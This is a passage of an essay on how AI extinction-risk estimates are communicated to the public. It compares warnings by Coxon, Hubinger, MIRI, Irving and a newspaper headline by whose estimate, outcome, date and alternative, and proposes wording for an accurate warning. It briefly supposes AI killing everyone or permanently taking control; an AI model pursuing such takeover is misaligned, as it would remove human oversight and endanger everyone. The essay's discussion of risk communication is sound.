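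By the time he published this on 28 September, Coxon's post had drawn well over 100 million views, which suggests that a warning can frighten people before any such event. But reading a post takes less conviction than changing a vote or giving up a useful product, and AI development continued rapidly. The subject held the public's attention in September, but this does not show that people feared extinction as much as the ten percent figure would justify.

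The two findings can both be true, because the choices between gambles involved money, which people can easily imagine losing. The airplane comparison makes the loss from AI similarly easy to imagine, which probably explains much of its effect. But a frightening image can also make people ignore the number. Someone who would refuse to fly whether the chance of a crash was 10 percent, 1 percent or 0.1 percent is reacting to the thought of a crash, so we can learn little from their answer about which of those risks from AI they would accept.

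### An accurate short version

A short warning can avoid most of these misunderstandings if the speaker makes clear who made the estimate, what outcome it covers, by what date, and compared with which alternative. None of the statements below includes all four.

| Statement | Whose estimate | Of what | By when | On what course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon | "The people building AI" | AI "could kill us all", with no probability | The end of the decade | Not stated |
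| Hubinger | His own | AI kills all humans: over 10% | Within a decade | Not stated |
| MIRI | Its research leaders | Human extinction: over 90% | No date | No aggressive policy response |
| Irving | His own | Everyone dies: about 50% | No date, but decided within two to ten years | Not stated |
| The Irish Times' title | Nobody named | AI kills everyone: 10% | 2030 | Not stated |

Hubinger's post was better than its reputation, since it left out only the risk of the alternatives. That omission is serious, though, because a listener who knows only the risk of the present course has reason to worry but no basis for choosing between policies.

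A speaker who believed the numbers could say, "My guess is that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone or permanently taking control by 2036 if companies keep racing, and a one in thirty chance if they all slow down."

The word "guess" makes clear that nobody has measured the risk, and naming both outcomes keeps people from treating survival as safety. The speaker's case for slowing down is the gap between the two chances, nearly seven percentage points. Someone who cannot give a second number, even roughly, may still be right to be afraid but is not yet ready to recommend a policy. An editor would probably cut the second half of the sentence to make a headline, so the speaker should be ready to repeat that half.
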